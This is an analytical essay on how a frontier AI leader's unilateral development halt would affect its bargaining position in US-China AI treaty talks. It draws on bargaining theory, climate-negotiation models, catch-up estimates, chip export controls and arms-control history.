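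In most real talks, the sides discount the future and also risk a collapse. The survey by Binmore and colleagues gives a formula for this case. The disagreement point is an average of the points that would apply under each pressure alone, weighted by the discount rate and the rate at which talks collapse. If both states discount the future by 1 percent a month and the talks have a 1 percent monthly chance of collapsing, the two weights are equal and the leader gets 48.75. If the monthly chance of collapse is 3 percent instead, the leader gets about 52.

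The value of deliberately walking out is not an input to the formula, and it matters only if it is higher than the share the formula gives.

### A halt with an end date

A leader that plans to restart if the talks fail has given up less than one that would stay halted indefinitely. But if neither side ever declares the talks over, the leader may stay halted for years while the follower loses little by waiting. Setting a date for the halt to end would limit the leader's losses.

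In the running example, suppose the states exchange offers every month, with discount factors of 0.99, and everyone knows that the leader will resume racing after 12 months if there is no treaty. Until then, the inside options are 15 and 30, as in a halt. Afterwards they return to 30 and 20, and the states can keep negotiating. By backward induction, the leader gets about 54 if the states settle at the start, compared with 55 if it never halts. If the halt would last five years, the leader gets about 50.

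These figures assume that the leader can recover its old position. If the follower gained enough ground during the year that racing afterwards would be worth 25 to each side, the leader would get about 49. The leader's share also depends on whether the follower believes the leader would restart on the agreed date.

The outcome is harder to predict if the leader can restart at any time. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) extended Rubinstein's game by letting the sides choose actions that determine their payoffs in each period without a deal, and found that the game can have many equilibria. In the simplest case, a leader that would gain more by racing than by staying halted has reason to resume as soon as the follower refuses an offer. The follower should expect this, so the halt barely weakens the leader's bargaining position. This reasoning doesn't apply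 to a government that prefers to stay halted because it fears the race, so its inside option stays low while the talks last.

Concessions during the talks may also strengthen the rival permanently. In a model by Compte and Jehiel that Cunyat examines, each offer raises the value of the other side's outside option, so a generous early offer can give it a reason to leave. If the bargainers would lose enough by leaving, they open with offers they don't expect to be accepted and settle only after a delay. A halt before the talks could similarly strengthen the follower, which keeps any ground it gains even if the leader later restarts.

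## What happens in climate models when one country cuts back before negotiating?

The closest formal work on acting alone before talks comes from climate economics. Governments have often cut emissions ahead of a treaty, partly to set an example. In most of the models, the country that cuts first ends up worse off, because other countries cut less in response and then get better terms. It does better if the others learn something new from its cut.

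### How the other country responds

In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) studied two countries whose emissions harm both, where one cuts more than its own interest requires. In the version of the model in Brandt's *Unilateral actions* (2003), each country benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own. Each extra unit of reduction is worth less as the total cut rises, and costs more as a country's own cut grows. So when one country cuts more, the other has less reason to cut and cuts less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. The second country offsets only part of the first one's extra cut, so total emissions still fall if there is no treaty.

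In an invented example with two countries, each country cuts its emissions by *q*, and the two cuts add up to *Q*. Each country's benefit is 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 and its cost is *q*²/2. Cutting one more unit gains a country 12 − *Q* and costs it *q*, so each country cuts until *q* = 12 − *Q*. Without a treaty, each country cuts 4 and gets 56 after costs. If country A commits to a cut of 6, country B cuts 3 instead of 4.

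A treaty that maximizes the two countries' combined payoff has each cut 4.8, which brings that payoff to 115.2. The table assumes that the countries can pay each other and that they split the surplus above their fallbacks equally, as in Nash's model.

| | A cuts | B cuts | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early cut, no treaty | 4 | 4 | 56 | 56 |
| No early cut, treaty | 4.8 | 4.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
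| A commits to 6, no treaty | 6 | 3 | 49.5 | 63 |
| A commits to 6, then a treaty | 4.8 | 4.8 | 50.85 | 64.35 |

A's early cut therefore leaves A 6.75 worse off once there is a treaty. A pays B that amount for the same cuts the two would have agreed on without the early cut. Slightly more than half of the loss comes from the rise in B's fallback, and the rest from the drop in A's own.

The surplus also shrinks, from 3.2 to 2.7, because the early cut has already achieved some of what the treaty would. If negotiating and ratifying a treaty cost the two countries 3 units between them, they would sign one before the cut but not after it.

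All of this depends on A keeping its cut at 6 if the talks fail. With B cutting 3, A would do better to cut 4.5. B would then cut a little more, and the two would gradually return to cutting 4 each. If B expects this, both fallbacks stay at 56 and A's terms don't change. Hoel avoids this problem by assuming that the country values its own cuts for reasons outside the ordinary costs and benefits. In the example, A would have to value each unit of its own cut at an extra 3. Brandt objects that this leaves the motive unexplained, and that a country guided only by its costs and benefits would never cut first in this model.

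### Can an early cut raise total emissions?

Hoel also found that an early cut can raise total emissions, and doubted that environmental groups were wise to push their governments to act alone. The early cut has no such effect in the table, where the treaty cuts total 9.6 with or without A's early move. When countries can pay each other freely, they do best to choose the cuts with the largest combined payoff and then settle who pays whom, so a change in the fallbacks changes the payment but not emissions. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) also allows side payments, and the agreed emissions are again the best ones for the two regions together, given what each did before the talks. Hoel's result therefore depends on countries being unable to compensate each other fully.

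Suppose the countries can't pay each other and neither is technically able to cut more than 6. Without an early move, they still agree to cut 4.8 each. If A has already committed to cutting 6, B's best response is to cut 3, and only further cuts by A could persuade B to do more. Since A can't cut any further, there is no treaty, and the total cut stays at 9 instead of rising to 9.6.

This result depends on A being unable to cut more than 6, though. Without that limit, under Nash's rule, A would cut about 6.2 and B about 3.5. The total would be a little over 9.7, so emissions would be lower than if A had waited.

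An AI leader that has already halted is in a similar position to A. It has given away what the follower most wanted, so it must offer something else, such as chips or market access. If it has enough to offer, halting early changes what it must give the follower to get a treaty, but not what the treaty limits.

### When neither side knows the other's costs

In these examples, the two countries always sign a treaty if it would benefit both. Real talks often fail because each side hides how much it would accept. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, found that a unilateral commitment makes agreement less likely when countries don't know what the other would accept.

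In a simple version of the model, two countries, A and B, can each make one contribution, such as closing their coal plants. Each contribution is worth 10 to both countries. It costs the contributor 10 plus an extra amount that only the contributor knows, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. Neither country would contribute alone, but both gain if both contribute. A proposes a payment from one country to the other, and B accepts or refuses.

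Suppose A's extra cost is 5. If A hasn't contributed yet, it does best to demand a payment of 2.5 from B in return for contributing. B accepts if its extra cost is below 7.5, which happens 75 percent of the time. If A has already contributed, B gets the benefit whatever it does, so it will contribute only if A covers its extra cost. A's best offer is 5, which B accepts half the time. A now has less to gain from a deal, so it takes a bigger risk of refusal.

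The early move doesn't harm the climate in this example, because the average number of contributions is 1.5 either way. Without the move, there is a 75 percent chance of two contributions. With it, one contribution is certain and there is a 50 percent chance of another. But A's average payoff falls from 5.6 to −2.5.

*To Commit or not to Commit?* (Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann, 2014) tested the model on 360 people in a Magdeburg laboratory, with 150 bargains in each condition. When a refusal ended the game, pairs reached agreement 72 percent of the time without an early contribution and 36 percent with one. When players could still choose to contribute after a refusal, the gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Letting them chat for three minutes beforehand raised agreement in both conditions, and the gap became significant again.

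The version with chat is the most like diplomacy, so its result deserves some weight. But the experimenters required player A to contribute early, so player B couldn't take the contribution as a sign of A's goodwill or beliefs. Governments that act early usually hope that others will see their action as such a sign.

Moving first can help even when countries have private information. Helm and Wirl (2016), in *Climate Policies with Private Information*, modelled countries that hide how much they would pay to protect the climate, and found that a commitment made before negotiations always lowers total emissions. This is compatible with Konrad and Thum's result, because acting early can reduce emissions and still make a treaty less likely.

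### Holding back before the talks

If early cuts weaken a country's bargaining position, countries that expect talks have a reason to cut less beforehand. Beccherle and Tirole model two regions that set their own policies now and negotiate later. A region's current policy affects how cheaply it can cut pollution later, and so what each side would get if the talks failed.

Beccherle and Tirole identify two reasons for a region not to cut emissions before negotiating. The first, which they call brinkmanship, is that a region with more dirty industry would pollute more if there were no deal, which lowers the other region's fallback. This matters most for a strong bargainer, because it captures most of the surplus from a deal. The second applies to a weak bargainer, which gets little beyond its own fallback and so prepares for talks to fail. It would pollute more without a treaty than under one,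 so dirty plants would be more useful to it if talks failed. If each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last, a region has a further reason to commit to high pollution, because doing so makes the other region cut more when there is no deal.

One of their applications is investment in clean industry. Suppose a region can clean up a fraction *x* of its industry early, at a cost of *x*²/2, and later clean up a fraction *y* of what remains, at a cost of *y*²/2 for each unit remaining. Each unit of pollution costs each region 0.4, and the two are equally strong bargainers. Their formulas then give these results:

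| | Industry cleaned up early | Industry still polluting at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty from the start | 48% | 10% |
| Treaty later | 28% | 14% |
| No treaty ever | 32% | 41% |

In this example, the prospect of a later treaty makes each region do less early on than it would if it expected no treaty. Final pollution is still much lower than without a treaty, although Beccherle and Tirole show that it can be higher with some costs. Early effort is always below the level that would be best for both regions, but it isn't always below the no-treaty level. In one symmetrical version of the model, it equals the no-treaty level.

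A government that expects AI talks in two years has a similar reason to build data centres now, because they would make it a more dangerous competitor if the talks failed. Waiting for a treaty before halting may protect a state's bargaining position, but if every state waits, they will arrive at the talks with more capable AI and more chips to dispose of. Beccherle and Tirole suggest that countries unable to agree on an ambitious climate treaty should at least limit the sale of pollution permits for future years, since those permits commit them to pollute. An interim cap on new data centres might serve the same purpose for AI.

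### A cut that persuades others

Brandt found that cutting emissions first can be rational because of what it reveals about a country's costs. If countries' costs are unrelated, however, signalling makes matters worse. Each country cuts less to convince the others that its costs are high, so that they will cut more.

The incentive reverses if costs are the same everywhere. If one country discovers that wind power is cheap, it is cheap for others too, and they will cut emissions more once they know. But the country can't persuade them with a report, because a country that had found high costs would also want to publish a report claiming they were low. It has to cut its own emissions by so much that a high-cost country wouldn't do the same.

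Suppose both countries in the emissions example believe cuts cost three times as much as they really do. A secretly learns the true cost and then chooses its cut, and B responds.

- If B took A's word for it, A would cut only 2.4 and leave more of the work to B.
- A country with high costs would also gain from cutting 2.4 if B believed its costs were low, so a cut of that size proves nothing. Pretending stops being worthwhile at about 4.2.
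- A therefore cuts 4.2. B concludes that costs are low and cuts 3.9. If costs had really been high, A would have cut 1.9 and B 2.5.

A gets 55.6 by cutting back first, compared with at most 46.1 if B still believed that costs were high. Cutting first weakens A's bargaining position only slightly. If the two then negotiate from these new fallbacks, A gets 57.0 and B gets 58.2, whereas each would have got 57.6 if both had known the costs all along. If they had instead agreed on equal cuts while B still believed that costs were high, A would have got only 52.9.

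This is a good reply to Hoel, but it relies on strong assumptions. Brandt finds that acting first brings less benefit when costs differ more between countries, or when the first country can get only a rough estimate of its own costs. Brandt also describes a curse on the country that moves first, similar to the way the winner of an auction often overpays. Governments differ in how much they expect others to respond, and the most optimistic one acts, so others will probably respond less than it expected.

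Technology can produce a similar effect without signalling. Golombek and Hoel's *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* shows that if cleaner technology spreads between countries, cuts by one group need not raise emissions elsewhere. Brandt's own example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The talks seemed about to fail until American producers developed cheap substitutes and stopped resisting a ban.

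An AI halt could reveal how hard it is to stop, for instance whether an economy does well on existing models and whether inspectors can monitor chips reliably. It could also reveal how much the leader fears its own systems, although the follower might attribute the halt to power shortages or public opposition.

As in Brandt's model, the halt convinces the follower only if a government that saw little danger wouldn't do the same. An early end date and a quick restart protect the leader's fallback position, but they also mean that it gives up little by halting, so the halt is weak evidence that it fears the danger. The leader can make the halt more convincing by making it harder to reverse, but then it loses more if the follower isn't convinced.

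### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Hoel's result and the worked example both depend on cuts being substitutes, meaning that when one side cuts more, the other cuts less. Many people expect the opposite in an AI race, because a rival that is racing mainly out of fear of losing should slow down when the leader stops. Whether a rival would slow down depends on what it wants.

Gan's illustrative payoffs for an AI pause resemble the climate case. The follower gains 0.4 from advancing if the leader races and 0.7 if the leader has halted, so the halt gives the follower more reason to advance.

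But suppose the follower cares less about winning and more about avoiding domination. It might then get 0.2 instead of 0.6 if it halts while the leader races, and 2.3 instead of 3.2 if it advances alone. If a two-sided race is still worth 1.0 to it and a joint halt 2.5, racing leaves it 0.8 better off when the leader races and 0.2 worse off when the leader halts. The follower would therefore respond to a halt by halting too, and both states would get 2.5 without a treaty. Nobody outside the follower's government can be sure which set of payoffs is closer to its view, and a leader that halts first is betting that it's the second.

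A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, so each country's cut adds to the total reduction. But if the risk from AI comes mainly from the most advanced system in the world, a follower achieves little by slowing down while the leader is still racing. Once the leader stops, the follower's own programme becomes the main source of danger, including to itself. That gives the follower a better reason to slow down than any country has in Hoel's model, although this might not influence a follower that is still some way behind until it catches up.

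The climate models also leave out power. In the emissions example, A's worst outcome is a payoff of 49.5 instead of 56. If A regrets the cut, it can go back to cutting 4 the next year, and B can't use its better result to impose anything on A in the meantime. A follower that overtook a halted AI leader might be able to impose its will through cyberattacks or military superiority, and the leader couldn't undo the loss by restarting. The climate models therefore probably understate how much a leader could lose by moving first if its rival would keep racing.

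## How much leverage does a halted leader keep, and for how long?

A halted leader doesn't lose its leverage all at once, because it can restart and still controls things the follower wants. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch a halted leader, but much of the leader's advantage can disappear in the first half of that year. Its control over advanced chips may last longer, though chips help in a negotiation only if the leader is willing both to withhold them without a deal and to supply them as part of one.

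### The time a follower needs to catch up

Gan measures the leader's advantage as a gap in capability, *G*. The follower's own research moves at speed *a*, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. (This δ is not the discount factor of Rubinstein's model.) Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by

*a* + δ*G*.

As the gap closes, copying contributes less and less.

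To find when the gap reaches zero, we add the constant *a*/δ to it. The sum shrinks at the steady rate δ, so after *t* months it equals (*G* + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*), where *G* is now the gap at the moment of the halt. The follower catches up when the sum has fallen to *a*/δ. That happens when e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*/*a*, and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

*T*\* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ.

Suppose we count capability in months of the leader's normal progress. The follower is 6 units behind and has been keeping pace, so it gains 1 unit a month. If 0.8 of that comes from copying and 0.2 from its own research, then *a* is 0.2 and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133. The catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or 12.1 months. A follower that gained the whole unit from its own research would need 6 months.

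Gan uses a fuller version, in which computing power grows and better AI speeds up AI research, and assumes that the follower catches up in 12 months. The assumption comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly a year. Gan works out how much copying would make both figures true, and finds that diffusion would have to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month. With constant research speeds, copying would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead were four months and 58 percent if it were eight. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates of what either country can do.

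The answer is sensitive to how much of the follower's initial progress came from copying. If that share were 41 percent instead of 81, and the follower were still six months behind, Gan's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 7.6.

### What the leader loses along the way

In the running example, a halt that helps the follower moves the leader's and follower's fallbacks from 30 and 20 to 15 and 30. Suppose they move in proportion to how much of the gap has closed. With the numbers above, Nash's formula gives these results:

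| Months since the halt | Gap left | Leader's fallback | Follower's fallback | Leader's share of a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 23.8 | 24.1 | 49.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 19.7 | 26.9 | 46.4 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 16.9 | 28.7 | 44.1 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 15 | 30 | 42.5 |

The leader's share falls by 12.5 over the year, and more than two-thirds of that loss comes in the first six months, when there is still a lot to copy. A leader with a year's catch-up time therefore has a strong bargaining position for less than a year, and it should try to finish the talks in the first few months.

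This pattern depends on why the lead matters. If any lead at all is enough, the leader loses nothing until month 12 and then loses everything. If the goal is to be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the leader may lose nothing even then. Gan works out a case in which the leader waits for three years while the follower keeps advancing and overtakes it. The leader restarts at month 36 and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

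The leader can do this because its data centres keep growing during the halt. In Gan's scenario, its research capacity doubles every year, so after three years it is eight times as large, and work that would once have taken 18 months takes 3.6 months. The ability to resume is therefore a large part of a halted leader's leverage, as long as it keeps building data centres and keeps its researchers. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would restrict both chips and research, so a leader that adopted those limits early and alone would give up much more than one that only stopped training new models.

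### Slowing down instead of halting

A leader can also slow down. If it advances at speed *v*, and the follower's own research advances at speed *a*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/δ, where both sides progress at the same rate. The follower can overtake only if *v* is less than *a*.

In the example, if the leader moved at half its normal speed, its lead would shrink from 6 units and level off at about 2.25. At a tenth of its normal speed, it would fall behind after about 16 months. Even at half speed, the leader would lose some leverage, because with the smaller lead the follower could catch up within about seven months of a full halt.

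In the fuller version of Gan's model, the leader normally spends half of its computing power on capability research, but it could keep its lead by spending 0.86 percent, less than a fiftieth of the usual amount. This is because the follower's research is slow and the returns to research diminish quickly in the model. If the leader spends only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

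But a leader that moves this slowly reduces the risk only a little if the follower races. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 72 percent if the leader does just enough research to stay ahead until it finishes, compared with 80 percent if both race at full speed. Spending 5 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety lowers the chance to 41 percent. These figures assume, as before, that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes.

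The leader can also try to slow the follower. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. Gan uses these cuts as rough stand-ins for hardware restrictions and better security around algorithms, respectively. Neither measure adds much time alone. In the simpler formula, halving both *a* and δ exactly doubles the catch-up time. To double it by restricting research alone, the leader would have to cut the follower's research speed by about five-sixths.

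### How far behind is China?

In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that outsiders can't easily train for. It then gave each model a single ability score, using a statistical method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared only about two months behind.

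Estimates of the lead then dropped sharply in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, quotes Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica as saying that Chinese models used to be six to nine months behind and might now be only two or three. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive had estimated the company's lead at 6 to 12 months.

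Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking, however. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a test of writing working exploits, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks. The best models did so in about 20. A government that cares mainly about military power might give these results more weight than a general average.

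The most recent figures conflict. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match earlier frontier scores, and on December 3 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. But the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the United States is pulling away again. On the index Qi uses, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best American model scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Part of the change comes from the index, which added harder and less public tests in October. That Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranks twelfth on the new one.

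So the plausible range for released models is about three to eight months. None of these tests covers the stronger models that companies haven't released. The table applies Gan's constant-speed formula to both ends of the range. For a follower that has been keeping pace, the ratio of catch-up time to lead depends only on how much of its progress comes from copying.

| Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time if 3 months behind | Catch-up time if 8 months behind |
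|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 8 months |
| Half | 4.2 months | 11.1 months |
| Four-fifths | 6.0 months | 16.1 months |

The uncertainty about copying therefore matters about as much as the uncertainty about the lag. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) criticize the usual debate on similar grounds. They ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. To answer that, they separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They think distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, deserves particular attention because its effect may be large and it is relatively easy to fix.

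Distillation probably happens on a large scale. After Kimi K3 came out, the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of it, and in September it issued a security warning. But we can't infer from this whether copying supplies a third of China's progress or four-fifths. Qi Ruifeng credits much of China's earlier catch-up to better algorithms, architectures and training efficiency, which would mostly count as China's own research. He also observes that American companies are now trying to cut off the flow of capability. If they succeed and the gap widens, that would suggest copying had been important. If China keeps pace anyway, a halted leader would have less time than Gan's 12 months.

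### What chips are worth in the talks

Control over advanced chips is the most obvious leverage a leader keeps after a halt. It can stop training new models and still decide who may buy the hardware to train them. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy in the Biden White House, expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms have. Before the presidents' May summit, McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that closing the loopholes in export controls could widen the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24.

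In the running example, export controls that held the follower's fallback at 20 instead of 30 would raise the halted leader's share under Nash's formula from 42.5 to 47.5. This is also the basic reason to keep the controls until there is a deal. A leader that lifts them first improves its rival's prospects in a race and gets nothing for it. If it lifts them as part of the treaty, it can ask for something in return.

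A threat to withhold chips is also more credible than a frightened government's threat to race, because withholding them costs some export revenue but carries little of the danger of racing.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) base their proposal in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* on a threat of this kind. They argue that China won't agree to any deal on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal that slows both sides.

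The running example shows why a threat could matter. Suppose a treaty froze the current lead, the two states couldn't pay each other, and the follower got 18. The follower would refuse, because it gets 20 from racing. If throttling would cut the value of racing to 12, the follower would prefer the treaty. The leader could instead add 5 units' worth of technology or market access, raising the treaty's value to the follower to 23. A halt makes both methods harder. Once the leader has stopped and the follower's fallback has risen to 30, throttling has to take away more than 12 units, up from just over 2 before the halt.

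A threat to withhold chips gives the follower a reason to sign only if signing would bring the chips back. Some supporters of the controls don't want to offer that. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation". McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of AI talks, and expects that if China saw itself falling rapidly behind, it would accept limits on its own AI to get limits on American AI. That would work only if the United States kept advancing. If it had already halted, China would have the American limits without giving anything up, and permanent export controls would give it no reason to bargain.

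Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and oppose any treaty. They expect China to sign only if it can gain by cheating. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent for as long as possible, and they see nothing worth trading these controls for.

### How long will the chip lever last?

Washington has been selling some of this leverage for money. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trump announced that American firms could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of the approved chips. An opinion piece in The Washington Times said that by May 2026 no sales of Nvidia's H200 chip had gone through, and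 that the American commerce secretary had named Chinese policy as an obstacle.

China's reluctance to depend on American technology makes chips a weaker offer. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written when the Trump administration allowed sales of the less powerful H20, explains that American plans to keep China dependent clash with Beijing's push to supply itself. A government with that aim would discount any promise of chips that the next American president could cancel. Chips would also speed up the follower's research, leaving the leader less time to respond if the treaty fails. Lower tariffs or wider access to American markets wouldn't have this drawback, though they might matter less to a government that wants computing power.

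American policy is still unsettled. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in November, but that same month *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between trading the controls away and enforcing them properly, but considered a path between the two more likely. A follower has little reason to give up AI development to get the controls lifted if it expects them to leak, or expects Washington to lift them for an unrelated trade deal.

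China's chipmaking is also improving. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines and has reportedly made some at 5 nanometres, though at high cost and with many defects. Tech Policy Press adds that export restrictions have repeatedly done less to freeze the gap than hoped. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the West's industrial chokepoints will last five to ten years, but this is thin evidence, since they note that an AI model largely wrote that section. Even five years would be several times Gan's catch-up time, so a leader that halted could lose its lead in models years before it lost its advantage in hardware.

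### Why China might distrust a deal under pressure

Pressure works differently if the weaker side expects the stronger one to use the treaty against it. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports that when an American visitor to Beijing brought up U.S.-Soviet nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

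Chinese commentators read American calls for restraint in a similar way. After the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September, experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026) said that those who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it shows what the government is content to have people hear, but perhaps not what its leaders believe.

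These doubts could make throttling backfire. If Chinese leaders think the United States will hold them back whatever they sign, they gain more from building their own chip industry than from bargaining. Export controls may then weaken China's fallback position now but strengthen it later. They also erode trust, and an AI treaty would need a lot of it. Supporters of the controls reply that China already distrusts the United States and that lifting the controls wouldn't change this.

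A halt might address some of the distrust. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two principles from a Chinese state television post published before the September talks: negotiators should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies. An American halt would largely meet the second. It would also test Treasury Secretary Bessent's claim that the United States can't pause because China won't, but the United States would bear the risk of that test. The post asked for investigations and outside audits of American companies, which would give up far less leverage than a halt.

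### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

The idea that a state should keep a programme going so that it can trade it away has a long history in nuclear arms control. In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptors meant mainly to protect American missile silos from a Soviet attack. Many scientists doubted that it would work. Nixon's government argued, among other things, that the United States would need it as a bargaining chip. In August the Senate let the programme continue by a single vote, which Vice President Agnew cast to break a tie.

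Talks with the Soviet Union opened that November. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The United States finished its site in North Dakota and shut most of it down within months.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, credited Safeguard with bringing the Soviets to negotiate seriously about missile defence. The timing gives this some support. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American case for limiting defences. A year later, a few days after the Senate voted money for Safeguard's predecessor, Sentinel, the Soviets announced that they were ready for talks.

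Sceptics point out that Soviet thinking was changing for other reasons. The Soviets doubted their own system around Moscow and had scaled it back by the late 1960s. In late 1970 they proposed a treaty on defences alone, but the Americans held out until they also got a five-year freeze on the number of offensive missile launchers. If the sceptics are right, Safeguard may have been unnecessary for the ABM Treaty but useful in winning the freeze. Historians also disagree about how much the freeze was worth, since it left the Soviets with more launchers than the Americans and didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile.

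That omission exposes a weakness in the strategy. Some officials had also seen missiles with several independently aimed warheads as something the United States could trade away, but it had a clear lead in them and chose to keep them. The Soviets deployed their own within a few years, and both sides ended up less secure. A government that builds something to trade away may later decide it is too valuable to give up, and the same could easily happen with an AI lead.

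### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

NATO made its threat more explicitly. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in western Europe. In the dual-track decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles in the meantime.

For years it seemed to fail. Talks opened in 1981, and Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of this kind. Many observers thought he had chosen this offer because he expected Moscow to refuse it. Huge protests followed in western Europe. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviets walked out. They returned to arms talks in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.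 It eliminated all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

Some historians conclude that the deployment worked. The Soviets gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, on terms close to Reagan's original offer, and Gorbachev later compared the American Pershing II missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending and end the confrontation with the West. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before him, had made no concessions when they faced the same missiles.

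Both accounts could be partly right. The American missiles gave Gorbachev something to gain by giving up the SS-20s, so they probably shaped the terms. But they don't explain why the Soviets agreed in 1987 and not in 1983. A leader that relies on pressure may have to wait for a different government on the other side.

Neither episode involves a state that stopped first, since the United States kept building Safeguard and deployed its missiles in Europe while it negotiated. A better parallel for a halt is Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. But Kennedy gave up very little by going first, because the United States had just finished a large series of tests and could have started again, and both sides were free to keep testing underground.

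Both bargaining chips also took years to produce a treaty. The ABM Treaty came three years after Nixon announced Safeguard, and the INF Treaty came eight years after NATO's decision. If an AI leader halted at the start of talks that long, it would lose its lead in models well before they ended, unless its rival halted too. It would then have to rely on hardware and on its ability to restart. It would also be asking China to make the kind of concession that Chinese strategists blame for the Soviet Union's decline.

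## Why can a coming shift in power defeat a deal both sides prefer?

A treaty can fail even when both sides would gain from it and each knows exactly what the other wants. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can't convincingly promise to keep to today's terms, and the other may prefer to act while it still has the advantage. The rising side could be a follower catching up with a halted leader, or a leader about to pull away.

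### Some deal is always better than a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), two sides can agree to split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The bargaining range therefore runs from $30 to $70 for either side, and its $40 width equals the war's combined cost.

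This is still true when one side is much stronger. If the first side would win 70 percent of the time, it would want at least $50 and the other side at least $10, which again leaves $40. Greater strength moves the range in favour of the stronger side but doesn't eliminate it. A power shift alone can't explain a war, because the two sides could adjust the terms.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why sensible leaders might still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and then misjudge each other. Or they may face a commitment problem, because one side would later gain by breaking the deal.

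A third possible reason is that the prize is indivisible. Being first to build superintelligence might be such a prize. But Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), points out that the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting. The loser would have no reason to accept the result, however, so this too is a commitment problem.

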